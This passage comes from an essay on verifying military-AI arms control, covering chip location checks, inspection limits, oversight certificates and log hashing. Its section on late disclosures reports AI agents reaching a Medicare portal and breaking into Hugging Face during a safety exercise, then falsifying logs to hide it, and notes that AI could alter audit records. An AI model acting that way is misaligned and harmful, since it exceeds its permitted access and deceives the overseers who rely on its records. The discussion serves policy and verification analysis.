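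The same paper proposes measuring how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 km away, allowing for the trip out and back. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. The test works only if the reply comes from the right chip, and it does not show what the chip was doing.

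### Doubts about inspection, and its costs

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has nothing comparable to the measurements used in nuclear verification. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could distinguish types of missile by the neutrons they gave off, and trained experts on both sides could repeat the measurement. No accepted instrument shows whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusions the whole field would accept.

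This objection is strong against a declaration that a military system is safe or always obeys its operators, but much weaker against a declaration of how many chips a state owns. An agreement limited to chips would therefore be easier to verify, though it might not address what worries governments most about military AI.

Inspection also creates risks for honest states. In the system Baker and colleagues describe, declarations of use would include model weights and training code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Information about who owns which chips is less sensitive, though an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their missile bases despite a similar risk.

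Governments and companies have resisted inspection before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Inspecting military AI raises both security and commercial concerns. An inspector who learned which images a targeting model misclassifies could tell an enemy how to disguise its tanks.

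Better technology may reduce that drawback. Confidential Computing, a security feature on some chips, is meant to let inspectors run an agreed test on a secret model and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues think hackers could probably break the current versions. An air force is unlikely to accept that risk for the software in its missiles, even if a company might accept it in a pilot.

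### Late disclosures by AI companies

Some incidents at AI companies in 2026 give limited evidence of what happens when organisations report on themselves. Google confirmed a May breach only after a press report in September. OpenAI delayed telling Australia that one of its AI agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In both cases, the public or the affected government depended for information on a company that had reasons to wait. Some of those reasons may have been good, since a company needs time to find out what happened and fix the security gap.

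In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the company worked out that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it could not have reported its role earlier. According to VOA, the agents falsified logs to try to conceal their activity.

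Officials sometimes sign a false declaration because subordinates have misled them. With AI, the records behind a national report could be false even if every official and engineer had been honest, because the AI system could have altered them. An auditor would therefore need logs that the system could not alter.

Companies are an imperfect guide to how states would behave. A regulator can fine a company, a court can order it to hand over documents, and its customers and staff can leave. These pressures should make companies more forthcoming than a defence ministry, which can classify its records and prosecute people who reveal them. But companies also worry about share prices and lawsuits, which matter less to ministries, and governments sometimes disclose an accident quickly because they fear that a rival will mistake it for an attack. The incidents were also accidents or breaches, not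 false inventories, and others may never have become public. They show that self-reports can arrive late, but are no basis for estimating how often states would lie about military AI.

### What could a certificate of oversight prove?

Suppose a government certifies that a human approves every attack by its AI-enabled weapons, but no outsider may inspect the weapons, see the logs or interview the operators. A government whose certification was false would have nearly as much reason to sign it as one whose certification was true.

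Suppose 95 per cent of compliant governments would issue the certificate, and 90 per cent of non-compliant ones would too. An observer who began with even odds that a government complies should multiply those odds by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, when it issues the certificate. Her confidence that it complies would rise from 50 to 51 per cent.

A rival that trusted a false certificate might keep its own weapons under human control while the other side did not. A truthful certificate could also cause trouble if rivals disbelieved it, as other governments disbelieved Iraq in 2002. If a state kept AI out of its nuclear command system, its rivals might still assume the opposite and automate their own systems in response. The honest state could reassure them by opening the system to inspection, but probably no nuclear power would allow that.

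A certificate would be more useful if it contained facts that others could check. A general promise of "human oversight" is hard to disprove. If an army reported that one officer had approved 1,200 targets in an eight-hour shift, readers could calculate that the officer spent an average of 24 seconds on each. The army could also name the official responsible, describe how it tests software updates, and state whether auditors outside the chain of command had seen the logs.

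The state could keep those logs private and give other governments a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If it later opened a log to investigators, they could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the log since then. The hash would not show that the original entries were true or that the log covered every weapon.

Even a bare certificate would show that a government had accepted a specific duty and that a named official had vouched for compliance. If leaked records later showed that nobody had reviewed the targets, the government could not claim that it had never promised to review them. Investigators would still need the leak, but they could compare it with the false certificate.
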